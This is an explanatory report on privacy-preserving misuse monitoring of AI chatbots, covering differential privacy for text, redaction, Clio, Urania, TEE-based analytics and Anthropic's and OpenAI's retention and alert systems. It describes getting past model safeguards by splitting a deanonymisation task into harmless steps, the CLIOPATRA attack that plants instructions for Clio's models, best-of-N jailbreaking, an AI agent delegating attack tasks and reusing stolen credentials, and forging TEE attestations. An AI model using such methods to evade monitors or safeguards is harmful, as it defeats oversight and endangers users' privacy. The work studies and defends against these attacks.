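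Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) ran several such methods on the same review in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*. The reviewer wrote that she had used a product once and it had helped, and begged the reader not to share her name or email address. The table shows the results.

| Method | What ε covers | Result at ε = 1,000 | Result at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MLM (word replacement) | One token | The first half is recognisable, the rest is nonsense | Nonsense |
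| DP-Prompt (private rewriting) | One token | The message, almost word for word | Random words |
| DP-BART (noisy embedding) | The whole text | Scraps of unrelated news | Nothing at all |

Only DP-Prompt at ε = 1,000 per token produced a faithful version of the review. The review has 17 words, so the ε for the whole text is at least 17,000. At ε = 10, which is already far too high for a meaningful guarantee, no method preserved the message.

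One could object that ε describes the worst case and that real attackers do less well. Li and colleagues tested this by showing an attacker the altered text and two possible originals. For the noisy-embedding methods, the attacker did little better than guessing, even at an ε of 1,000 or more. But those methods also destroyed most of the meaning. When the attacker saw the noisy numbers before the program turned them back into text, it could tell the originals apart almost every time at the weaker noise levels. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from a program that decoded the numbers badly. (Noisy embeddings can still give a useful average over a million users, as in the experiments described earlier.)

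Word replacement leaves more for an attacker to use. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) applied it to Yelp reviews by ten prolific reviewers. They used an ε of 1 to 3 per word, or 208 to 625 in total for a review of average length. An attacker who had trained on reviews with the same kind of noise identified the right reviewer 83 to 86% of the time, compared with 95% for the original reviews. Always guessing the most prolific reviewer would have been right about 17% of the time.

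Meisenbacher and colleagues then asked language models to restore the original wording from the noisy version. With GPT-4o mini, the restored reviews were closer in meaning to the originals than the noisy ones were, which would help an attacker trying to learn what someone said. However, the success rate for identifying the author fell to about 70%, probably because the model wrote in its own style.

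### The distance to the amplification ceiling

For a million users, the amplification formula works only up to a local ε of about 8.8. A phone that split this evenly among the 209 words of an average Yelp review would give each word 0.042. If each word were a choice between just two alternatives, the phone would send the right one 51% of the time.

Larger batches barely raise the ceiling. If all eight billion people on Earth took part, it would be about 18. Raising it to 208, the figure for the most heavily altered reviews, would take about 10^92 users, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

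The gap is so large because shuffling hides a user's report only among others that look the same. If a user writes 200 words about her divorce, no other phone will send the same words by chance unless the noise is strong enough to make the text meaningless.

### Guarantees for single words or similar texts

Researchers have responded with weaker definitions of privacy. A per-word guarantee makes it uncertain whether a given word was, say, "chemotherapy" or "physiotherapy". If the conversation also mentions an oncologist, a tumour and hair loss, a reader can still infer the treatment. The total ε for the text reflects this risk because it counts every word.

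Another approach, called metric differential privacy, protects texts according to how similar they are. It replaces the limit e^ε with

e^(ε · d(x, x′)),

where d is the distance in meaning between the two inputs x and x′. At ε = 1, the probabilities for two inputs at a distance of 0.5 can differ by a factor of at most 1.6. At a distance of 10, the factor can be 22,000. This makes sense for locations, where someone may be happy to reveal her city as long as her street stays secret. With conversations, the topic itself is often the secret. The definition does most to hide which cancer drug a user asked about, and least to hide that she asked about cancer and not about cooking.

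The word replacement methods above already use this weaker definition, so their total of 208 is not an ordinary local ε. The ordinary ε could be even higher for words that are far apart in meaning. Shuffling can't compensate for the weaker guarantee, because under this kind of noise only people with similar conversations are likely to send similar reports. Even a batch of a million might include no one else whose conversations resemble those of a user with a rare illness.

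A further compromise adds noise only to the risky phrases. *DP-IPI* (2026) tests this on clinical notes, where a program first finds details that could indirectly identify the patient. The altered notes were about as useful as notes without added noise, while methods that rewrote the full text lost more usefulness as ε fell. However, the guarantee covers only the phrases the program finds. As with redaction, any identifying details it misses leave the hospital unchanged.

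### Redaction tools

A redaction tool looks for names, phone numbers, account numbers and similar details and replaces them with placeholders. OpenAI released one called Privacy Filter in April 2026. Such tools are worth using because they keep usable card numbers from a contractor or thief who reads the text, but they are much worse at hiding who wrote it.

Wen and Li measured the difference on 143 of their artificial interviews, with 12 model configurations as attackers. They chose only interviews that at least one configuration had already solved, so the starting success rate is high.

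| Treatment | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and organisations | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a model trained on earlier attacks marked as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After masking with Microsoft's tool Presidio, 85.3% of the people were still identified by at least one attacker. A job description combined with a project and a span of years can be unique to one person, even without any names. Learning from earlier attacks greatly improved protection, and OpenAI or anyone else could build that into a future tool. But even adding false details stopped all the attackers in only 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models detected contradictions among the details, attributed them to transcription errors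 and still named the right person.

Pham and colleagues found that redaction was even less effective against their matching attack. They tested one tool that replaces names with placeholders and removes emoji, odd capitalisation and catchphrases, and another that rewrites everything in a formal style. Neither meaningfully changed the number of users the attack identified. The embeddings capture what a conversation is about, which these tools are designed to preserve. A user also counts as identified if just one of her conversations reveals who she is, so a defence has to work on all of them.

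A language model could rewrite the text without noise, but this gives up the formal privacy guarantee. *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025) found that such methods keep the text more useful but don't protect privacy better than methods that add noise.

Redaction also creates a problem specific to misuse data, because a good redaction tool removes details that an investigator would want to see, such as the phone number in a scam message or the web address in a phishing email.

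### Asking a fixed question on the device

A workable alternative is to leave the conversation on the phone, along with what it reveals about the user's style, job and illnesses, and send only the answer to a question that the developer has chosen in advance, such as "Did the user ask for help with phishing this week?" Every possible conversation then leads to one of two reports, so the noise only has to blur the difference between "yes" and "no". A local ε of 8, as in the earlier examples, is enough.

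The developer has to limit the number of questions. Twenty yes/no answers have 2^20 possible combinations, slightly more than a million, so without noise they could single out one person in a batch of a million. With ε0 = 8 for each answer, a report containing all twenty has a total local ε of 160 and gets no amplification. Having each phone answer one randomly chosen question, as described earlier, avoids this, but then only about a twentieth of the users answer each question.

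The more serious loss is that the developer learns nothing about misuse it didn't think to ask about. In the attack on the Anthropic interviews, for example, Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless steps, first asking whether an interview mentioned published work and then asking for papers that matched a description. A classifier on the phone that checked each request for attempts to unmask somebody would probably have returned "no" every time. Before January 2026, few developers would have thought to ask how often users look up the papers behind an interview.

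Even a long list of categories of personal detail leaves gaps. The detector that Mireshghallah and colleagues used on WildChat covers more than 20 types, but has no category for a question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. They drew up a list of sensitive topics only after studying real conversations, including 300 they had labelled by hand. They also found, unexpectedly, that 48% of translation requests contained personal details.

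A developer that stores chat logs can search last month's conversations when it learns of a new scam. It can't do this with old yes/no reports, which only cover the questions asked at the time. Phones that keep the user's chat history could run a new classifier over it and report on past months, but the extra report would add to each user's total ε, and people who misuse the system can delete their chats.

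The developer still needs some real conversations to find out which question to ask next. If too few users volunteer theirs, it could use a system such as Anthropic's Clio, which uses language models to summarise conversations on the server and passes on only the summaries.

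## Tests of systems that summarise conversations on a server

In Anthropic's Clio and two Google systems, a program reads the conversations and staff see only its results. Clio's users must trust the developer with their text, and must trust several language models to leave out private details. Google's Urania also needs access to the text, but differential privacy limits what its summaries can reveal. Another Google system, "provably private insights", decrypts the text only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where Google's staff can't read it.

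### Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic turns a large sample of Claude conversations into a map of topics:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. The system computes an embedding of each answer and groups similar answers into clusters.
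3. It drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model rates the descriptions for privacy, and the system removes any that could identify somebody.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. Clio offers no formal privacy guarantee, because Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply differential privacy to free text.

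To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio grouped the conversations into small clusters and then assigned each cluster to a topic from the list. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set covering 18 harmful topics, the figure was 84%. Part of the drop is probably due to the test data, because Claude tended to avoid writing realistic harmful conversations. Clio was given the list of topics in both tests. When it had to generate the broad topics itself, Tamkin and colleagues compared the results with the true topics and judged them sensible, but didn't calculate a score.

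To test privacy, a language model rated 5,000 real conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained something that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. This fell to 1.5% for the answers from step 1 and to zero for the cluster descriptions. The rating model had been right on 98% of a separate set of test examples. But it rates how identifiable somebody is from a text, so an illness mentioned without a name can be rated harmless. The test also didn't include anyone trying to extract information.

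Anthropic also uses Clio to find misuse, with much weaker privacy protection. The company switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check for this purpose, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to accounts. One cluster exposed a network of automated accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a misuse flag on each phone would have missed the network.

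Clio can also show where a misuse classifier goes wrong. Tamkin and colleagues compared the share of each cluster that Anthropic's classifiers flagged with a language model's rating of how worrying the conversations were. The two mostly agreed (correlation 0.71). Where they differed, the classifiers had often flagged people who wanted help with a CV or were discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had missed translations of sexually explicit text. A developer that counts misuse flags could check its own classifier in the same way.

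Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

### New questions about old conversations

Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" in 2026 and let outsiders use it. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR each used it to study their own questions about roughly 250,000 stored conversations, and received only categories, descriptions and counts (Anthropic, 2026).

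Since nobody reads the conversations, the researchers can easily overlook a badly worded question. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that, given a question about what went wrong in a conversation, the model will find a fault in every one, however ordinary. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual.

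### Planted conversations

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio. They mixed 1,000 public chats with an artificial medical conversation and tried to learn the patient's disease from the summaries. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations with instructions aimed at Clio's language models.

When Clio ran on Qwen models, the attack found the disease in about 65% of cases. On Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, it found the disease in 17% of cases and gave no answer in the rest, so it was never wrong when it gave one. A language model that guessed from the known facts alone was right in 22% of cases, but there was no way to tell which guesses were right.

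The attack succeeds less often in larger samples. With five known symptoms and Claude models, the success rate was 26% among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

Across the different models, Clio's privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible rating. It rated age, gender and symptoms as too general to identify anyone. Anthropic's test of 5,000 conversations relied on the same kind of rating, so its result of zero is weak evidence.

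Anthropic had commissioned its own audit for the pilot. Researchers at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the published clusters and failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. They worked only with the finished data and couldn't plant conversations. Anthropic considers planting impractical because the company reveals the sampling period only after a study, picks conversations at random and has staff review every cluster. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that criminals already run large numbers of automated accounts.

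Random sampling is probably the best of these defences. Suppose a study samples one conversation in 100, and the attacker needs about 50 planted conversations in the sample. The attacker must plant about 5,000. Even then, the study has a 99% chance of leaving out the target's conversation.

Minimum cluster sizes offer little protection against this attack, because planted conversations count towards the minimum. Differential privacy avoids this weakness because its guarantee holds even if the attacker wrote all the other conversations.

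OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes only totals that cover at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues haven't tested this system, but they think its design gives attackers little opportunity to extract free text. Planted chats could still inflate the totals.

### Urania

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, rebuilt this kind of system so that its summaries satisfy differential privacy:

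1. A language model summarises each conversation separately, and the system computes an embedding of the summary.
2. A differentially private algorithm chooses the centres of the clusters, using a privacy budget of ε_c. Each conversation joins the nearest centre.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster, using ε_size, and skips clusters that seem too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise using ε_hist and keeps the most common ones.
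5. A language model writes the cluster's summary from those keywords. It never sees a conversation.

The proof that the summaries are private adds up the privacy loss from each step. Step 1 adds none, because changing one conversation changes only one embedding. Step 2 adds ε_c and step 3 adds ε_size. Step 4 adds ε_hist only once, however many clusters there are, because each conversation belongs to a single cluster and can affect only that cluster's keywords. The total is ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist.

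Step 5 adds nothing to this total. Differential privacy limits the probability of every set of possible results, including the set of all keyword lists that would lead the model to write a particular summary, so the limit for that set also applies to the summary. The same reasoning covers anything else that a program computes from the keywords without going back to the conversations.

The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the language models working as intended. A user who plants instructions in a conversation can at most make the model in step 4 choose five unsuitable keywords. The list of keywords must also protect users' privacy. The developer can take it from public chats, or increase the total ε and derive it from the users' conversations.

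Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio on a public collection of chats. The table shows the share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found. The total includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even at ε = 5, which is a weak guarantee, Urania missed nearly everything, mostly because of its clustering. With more noise, the clustering algorithm produces fewer usable centres and puts many of them where there are hardly any conversations. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to 300 at ε = 5. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics disappear first, which is what a developer trying to detect a new scam would most need to know.

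A language model compared pairs of summaries and chose Urania's in 62 to 70% of cases. This doesn't mean much, because when it scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. For a chat in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio gave the summary "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania gave "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

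Liu and colleagues also tested whether the summaries leaked information, by trying to tell from them whether a set of 100 conversations included a particular sensitive one. They scored the attack by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The AUC was 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21. With only 200 runs, each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be chance.

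Annamalai and colleagues provide better evidence. Their attack on Clio was right every time it named a disease. Against a version of Urania whose keywords were the possible diseases, it was right in 15 to 51% of cases at ε = 25, depending on the language model, because the noise often put the wrong disease into the summary. At ε = 50, the range was 58 to 100%. Knop and Liu (2025) write in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that the guarantee makes it "impossible" for the language model to reveal sensitive data, which is too strong a claim for large values of ε.

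Urania's ε also applies to each conversation rather than each user. At the strictest setting in the table, simple addition gives a total ε of 100 for someone with 20 conversations in the data. Urania uses the central model, so the developer still holds the text.

### Provably private insights

Google's Recorder app, which runs on Pixel phones, records speech and transcribes it. Google wanted to know what people use it for, such as reminders or business meetings. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain how it finds out without seeing the transcripts. The underlying method, "confidential federated analytics", relies on attestation, in which a processor signs a statement of exactly which program it is running. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, give the details:

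1. Google publishes the source code of the programs that may handle transcripts and records a fingerprint of each program in a public log.
2. One of these programs, the key service, runs in a TEE and creates the encryption keys.
3. The phone checks the key service's attestation and confirms that the program is in the log. It also looks there for the "access policy", which names the programs that may process the transcript and the ε and δ they must use.
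4. The phone encrypts the transcript, attaches the policy and uploads both.
5. A processing program in another TEE asks for the decryption key. The key service checks that program's attestation and hands over the key only if the policy allows it.
6. Inside the TEE, a language model assigns the transcript to a topic. It handles one upload at a time and then clears its memory, so that no user's text can influence the result for another.
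7. A further program counts the topics and adds noise. Before the result can leave the TEE, the key service updates its record of which uploads have been used.

The public log prevents Google from secretly giving one user a weaker policy. The phone only has to check the key service, which then checks all the other programs.

The policy fixes the noise but not the language model's instructions, so Google can change the instructions after the phones have uploaded their transcripts. Even if the instructions are designed to single out one user, ε limits how much the counts can reveal about that user, because that user's transcript can change the counts only slightly.

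Lagzdin and Ramage give ε = 1 for the published chart of Recorder topics. If each transcript counts towards one topic, this requires noise of about 1.4 transcripts per topic, which is usual in the central model. The system can also discover topics that nobody listed in advance, but only if enough uploads share the same label. Under a rule that Liu and colleagues use for a similar purpose, a label would need about 19 uploads at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-8. That threshold would be low enough to detect a fairly new scam if the language model gave it the same name each time.

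The system's settings need noise as well. For example, the system uses the 83rd percentile of the uploads to set how many topics one upload may count towards. If it calculated the percentile exactly, an attacker could surround Alice's upload with 99 fake ones, chosen so that the percentile depended on hers alone. The system therefore adds noise to the percentile.

Lagzdin and Ramage call the guarantee "user-level", but according to the white paper by Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, it covers a single upload. If a phone uploads once a week at ε = 1, simple addition gives a total ε of 52 after a year. Google plans to let its engineers define the guarantee for a user over a chosen period.

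In the 2026 slides *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon reports that the system still runs only on ordinary processors, with Gemma 3 4B, a language model with four billion parameters. One batch holds up to about 100,000 inputs. If one user in 1,000 misused an AI system, a full batch with one input per user would contain about 100 cases. Models with more than 20 billion parameters are still difficult to run in this way, and Google hopes to use graphics processors and its own AI chips for them.

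Recorder uploads transcripts only from people who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", so a count of misuse would probably be too low, as with any reporting that people can turn off.

### Weaknesses of sealed processors

Google's engineers acknowledge that the system doesn't yet protect against side channels, such as the length of an upload, the time a program takes or the order in which it uses memory. The shuffler that Murakami and colleagues designed for a TEE hides its memory use, but doing the same for a language model would be much harder. The white paper also assumes that the processor's manufacturer doesn't cooperate with Google against users.

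In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech also presented a more direct attack on TEEs, called TEE.fail. They placed a device between the processor and its memory, recorded the traffic and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs. The Hacker News (2025) reported that in some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, even on fully updated machines. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

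SecurityWeek points out that TEE.fail requires physical access to the server. This would stop most hackers, but Google has access to its own servers, and the system is supposed to protect users even from Google.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor inside AMD's EPYC Milan chips and extracted a secret built into the hardware, which allowed them to forge attestations. They informed AMD in April 2026. Recorder's transcripts go to AMD processors with the same TEE technology, but Google doesn't specify which generation in its descriptions.

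An attacker who forged an attestation could present a program that copies transcripts as one of the approved programs. The key service would then give that program the keys, and the phones would not detect the substitution.

### Compared with shuffled reports

The table compares the three systems with a shuffled yes/no flag at a local ε of 8.

| System | Whom users must trust | Questions the developer can ask later | What a failure can expose |
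|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | The developer, and the language models that remove private details | Any, while it keeps the text | Private facts in the summaries if the models fail; all the text if someone breaks into the server |
| Urania | The developer | New topics and keywords, at an additional cost in ε | All the text if someone breaks into the server |
| Provably private insights | The processor's manufacturer, and the people who check the code | Any with a short answer, a limited number of times per upload | The transcripts if someone breaks the TEE |
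| Shuffled flag | The shuffler, and enough other users | None | One slightly noisy flag per user if the shuffler shares its records |

For a hosted chatbot, Clio and Urania require little new trust, because the developer already has the conversations. Provably private insights, like shuffling, is more useful for AI that runs on the user's own device.

In the white paper's example policy, each upload can contribute to only one result, so a developer that has used last month's uploads to count topics can't later search them for a new scam. It would have to keep some uploads unused, and could search those only until the key service deletes their keys. With shuffled flags, the developer can't use old data to answer a new question at all.

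However, users have much more to lose if somebody breaks the TEE, because the attacker can then read what they said, not just a yes/no flag.

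## Developers' accounts of detecting individual misuse

A developer that asks for misuse reports may want to know how common phishing is, or it may want to find the people who do it and close their accounts. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A shuffled count could have supplied a baseline, such as the number of users whose conversations raised the same concern, but it couldn't have led to any of the referrals, because a referral has to identify a person.

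### The limit on accusing one user

Differential privacy rules out finding offenders by design, and the limit follows directly from the definition. Let S be the set of all published results that would make the developer accuse one particular user. Call her guilty if her true flag is "yes". Then

Pr[accused if guilty] ≤ e^ε · Pr[accused if innocent] + δ.

At ε = 0.87, the value for the million yes/no flags, e^ε is about 2.4. A developer that accuses 1% of innocent users can therefore catch at most about 2.4% of the guilty ones. If 1,000 of the million users are guilty, the developer would make about 10,000 false accusations and at most 24 correct ones. To catch half of the guilty users, it would have to accuse at least 21% of the innocent ones, or about 209,000 people.

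This limit applies to anything the developer computes from the published results, so better analysis can't beat it. Even 2.4% is conceivable only if the developer already knows nearly everyone else's flag. Otherwise, it would do practically no better than picking names at random.

A larger ε would help the developer detect misuse but weaken users' privacy. To catch 90% of users who misuse the model while falsely accusing only one innocent user in 10,000, the developer would need an ε of at least 9.1, which is weaker protection than the local ε of 8 that users keep when the shuffler fails.

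A shuffler that recorded who sent each report could link the "yes" reports to their senders. But it could do the same with any user's report, so every user would have only the privacy guarantee given by the local ε.

The limit doesn't apply on the phone itself. A classifier there that detects a phishing request can block it or show a warning without sending a report to anyone, though the phone's owner may be able to disable the classifier.

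### Why Anthropic began keeping business conversations

Many business customers have used AI models under "zero data retention", meaning the developer processes their prompts and answers but doesn't store them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this by default for its most capable models, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and started keeping the text for at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule now applies to six models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from November.

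Anthropic says some attacks only become visible across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage campaigns, extortion campaigns and best-of-N jailbreaking as examples. In best-of-N jailbreaking, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Requests made with stolen passwords or access keys may also look harmless one by one and stand out only against the account's normal traffic. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

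These examples make the argument plausible, but Anthropic's explanation of the policy doesn't estimate how many attacks it would miss without the stored text.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless a system has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them.

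Anthropic expected customers to dislike its data retention requirement. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it acknowledged a real risk to its business but called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules.

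Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that companies generally accepted that monitoring has value, and many already monitor their own staff. They objected to adding another firm that holds sensitive data, because they would have to notify all their clients and change contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, inside information or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own employees to review any flagged text.

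### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI previewed a system meant to detect the same kinds of attack without letting its staff see the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says, as Anthropic does, that harmful intent often shows only when several interactions are read together. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access and what security tools can detect.

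Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide for buyers, describes OpenAI's technical instructions. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it suggests the following process:

1. An automated classifier checks each interaction.
2. If the classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and the response. It writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they must stay for 30 days.
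3. OpenAI keeps an index of these records, but no copies.
4. Automated systems compare related interactions and look for patterns of misuse.
5. If they find one, OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of the alert. The customer gets the full alert and can look up the conversations in its own records.

OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees can share the text in an appeal.

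The signal in step 5 is short, like a misuse report from a phone, but it isn't differentially private. It contains no noise, and OpenAI knows which customer it concerns, as enforcement requires.

OpenAI began introducing the system in phases on September 22, according to Convective. It had promised a technical white paper for the same month, and its developer documentation now refers customers to one. The documentation also lists two less private arrangements that OpenAI can impose on particular customers for particular models. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores encrypted text on its own servers, and people don't review it unless the law requires them to. Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI's staff may read text that its classifiers have flagged. OpenAI reserves this for cases where it believes doing so is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

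### Alerts that go to the customer

Anthropic changed its policy within two weeks of OpenAI's preview. In September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers. Prompts and answers go into the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of cyberattacks, stolen credentials or work on biological weapons, and send any alert directly to the customer. Customers can choose fully automated review, in which case no Anthropic employee reads the text.

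Anthropic opened a public beta of its misuse detection system to eligible customers on November 23. For each suspected threat, the system creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi (2026) explains that the customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. The beta is available through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, and Microsoft's service is due to follow. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, so the data never leaves its systems. Until they can switch to the new system, eligible companies may use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications.

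The table shows who gets to see what under each arrangement, with a shuffled misuse flag for comparison.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who can read flagged text | What the developer's staff learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | A few approved reviewers | The flagged conversation |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero retention | In the customer's storage | The customer | The customer, and the alert's category and severity |
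| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers | The flagged conversation |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with automated review | In the customer's cloud | The customer's security team | What the customer reports back |
| Shuffled misuse flag | On the user's phone | The user | The approximate number of flagged users |

Neither of the new systems covers consumers. OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for Claude's consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored those conversations. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use these models. It also notes that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, which is likely why they got a concession.

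### Doubts about verification

In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not yet check OpenAI's central claim that the system finds patterns across conversations without anyone at OpenAI reading them. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considers the design feasible because security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation. He thinks verification is the hard part. He adds that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information, so "zero retention" mostly changes where that information is kept and who has to investigate.

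Customers now have to review the alerts themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security teams at regulated firms that they will need staff for this. Convective says a company using OpenAI's system may hold up to 30 days of encrypted AI conversations, which its own access and retention rules must cover.

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when someone has stolen the customer's access key, because the customer is the victim and wants to stop the attack. It is less reassuring when the customer's own managers are responsible, or when criminals have set up a company to get access, because the alert would warn the offenders. OpenAI's design handles these cases better because OpenAI also receives the category and severity, although it must decide whether to close an account without seeing the evidence. Anthropic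 limits the risk by choosing who is eligible, and it still runs its real-time classifiers on all traffic.

Trusted execution environments could address part of Gogia's objection by letting customers check which program reads their text. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such hardware can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali also names problems with these designs, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because attackers keep changing their methods, so a developer has to revise its classifiers often and somebody has to check each new version.

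### Why shuffled reports can't link sessions

All these systems depend on linking requests from the same account, or linking related accounts. A shuffler removes the information needed to do this. In Houze's example, neither conversation looks harmful by itself, so a classifier that judges them separately flags neither. Even if it flagged both, the developer would see two "yes" reports in a batch of a million and couldn't tell that they belonged together.

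The phone could attach the same random number to all of its reports, letting the developer link them without knowing the user's name. But the linked reports would count as one long report. Four weekly flags with a local ε of 8 each would add up to a local ε of 32, and the amplification formula for a million users only applies up to about 8.8.

A better solution is for the phone to link the conversations itself. A classifier on the phone could check the past month's chats together for signs of one kind of misuse, such as preparation for a cyberattack. The result is still one bit, so the privacy loss is no greater than for any other misuse flag. The developer would learn how common this kind of misuse is, but not who is responsible.

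Running a classifier on each phone doesn't work for attacks spread over several accounts or devices, because each phone processes only its own part. For example, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts whose requests were suspicious only as a group. A skilled attacker could also split the work between devices to stay below the classifier's threshold.

Companies that don't want to admit to an incident could also send shuffled reports, but there are too few companies for this to work well. With δ = 10^-8, the amplification formula doesn't apply to a batch of 100 companies. With 1,000 companies, it applies up to a local ε of about 1.7, which gives an ε of about 0.9 after shuffling. Each company would send the wrong flag about 15% of the time, and the typical error in the count would be 16 companies. Anthropic could tell whether 5% or 20% of its customers had an alert that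 month, but it would miss smaller changes.

### Complaints that open only after enough people report

Between a count and a full log, there are schemes that keep complaints secret until enough people have complained about the same thing. FACTS, the Fuzzy Anonymous Complaint Tally System, does this for encrypted messaging, where the operator can't read what people send. Linsheng Liu, Daniel Roche and colleagues designed it in 2021 to slow the spread of false stories. In simplified form, it works like this:

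1. When somebody writes a new message, the server issues a tag that ties the message to its author. The server doesn't see the text. The tag stays with the message when others forward it.
2. The server keeps a long row of bits, all set to 0 at first. Each message corresponds to a set of positions in the row, and a complaint changes one of them to 1. The sets for different messages overlap, so the server can't tell which message a complaint concerns.
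3. Anyone who has received the message can work out its positions and count the 1s. Once there are enough, the app sends the message and its tag to the server, which then learns the text and the author.

The overlaps make the count slightly inaccurate, which is why the name includes "fuzzy". Prochlo's encryption uses a similar threshold, in which twenty shares of a key unlock a text, but it doesn't identify the author.

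Such a scheme matches identical text, so it would suit copied jailbreak prompts better than scams. People who receive a scam could report the phone number or web address in the message, which criminals are more likely to reuse than the wording. Prochlo's method would be unsafe for phone numbers, though, because it computes the key from the text itself, and a computer can try all ten billion ten-digit numbers.

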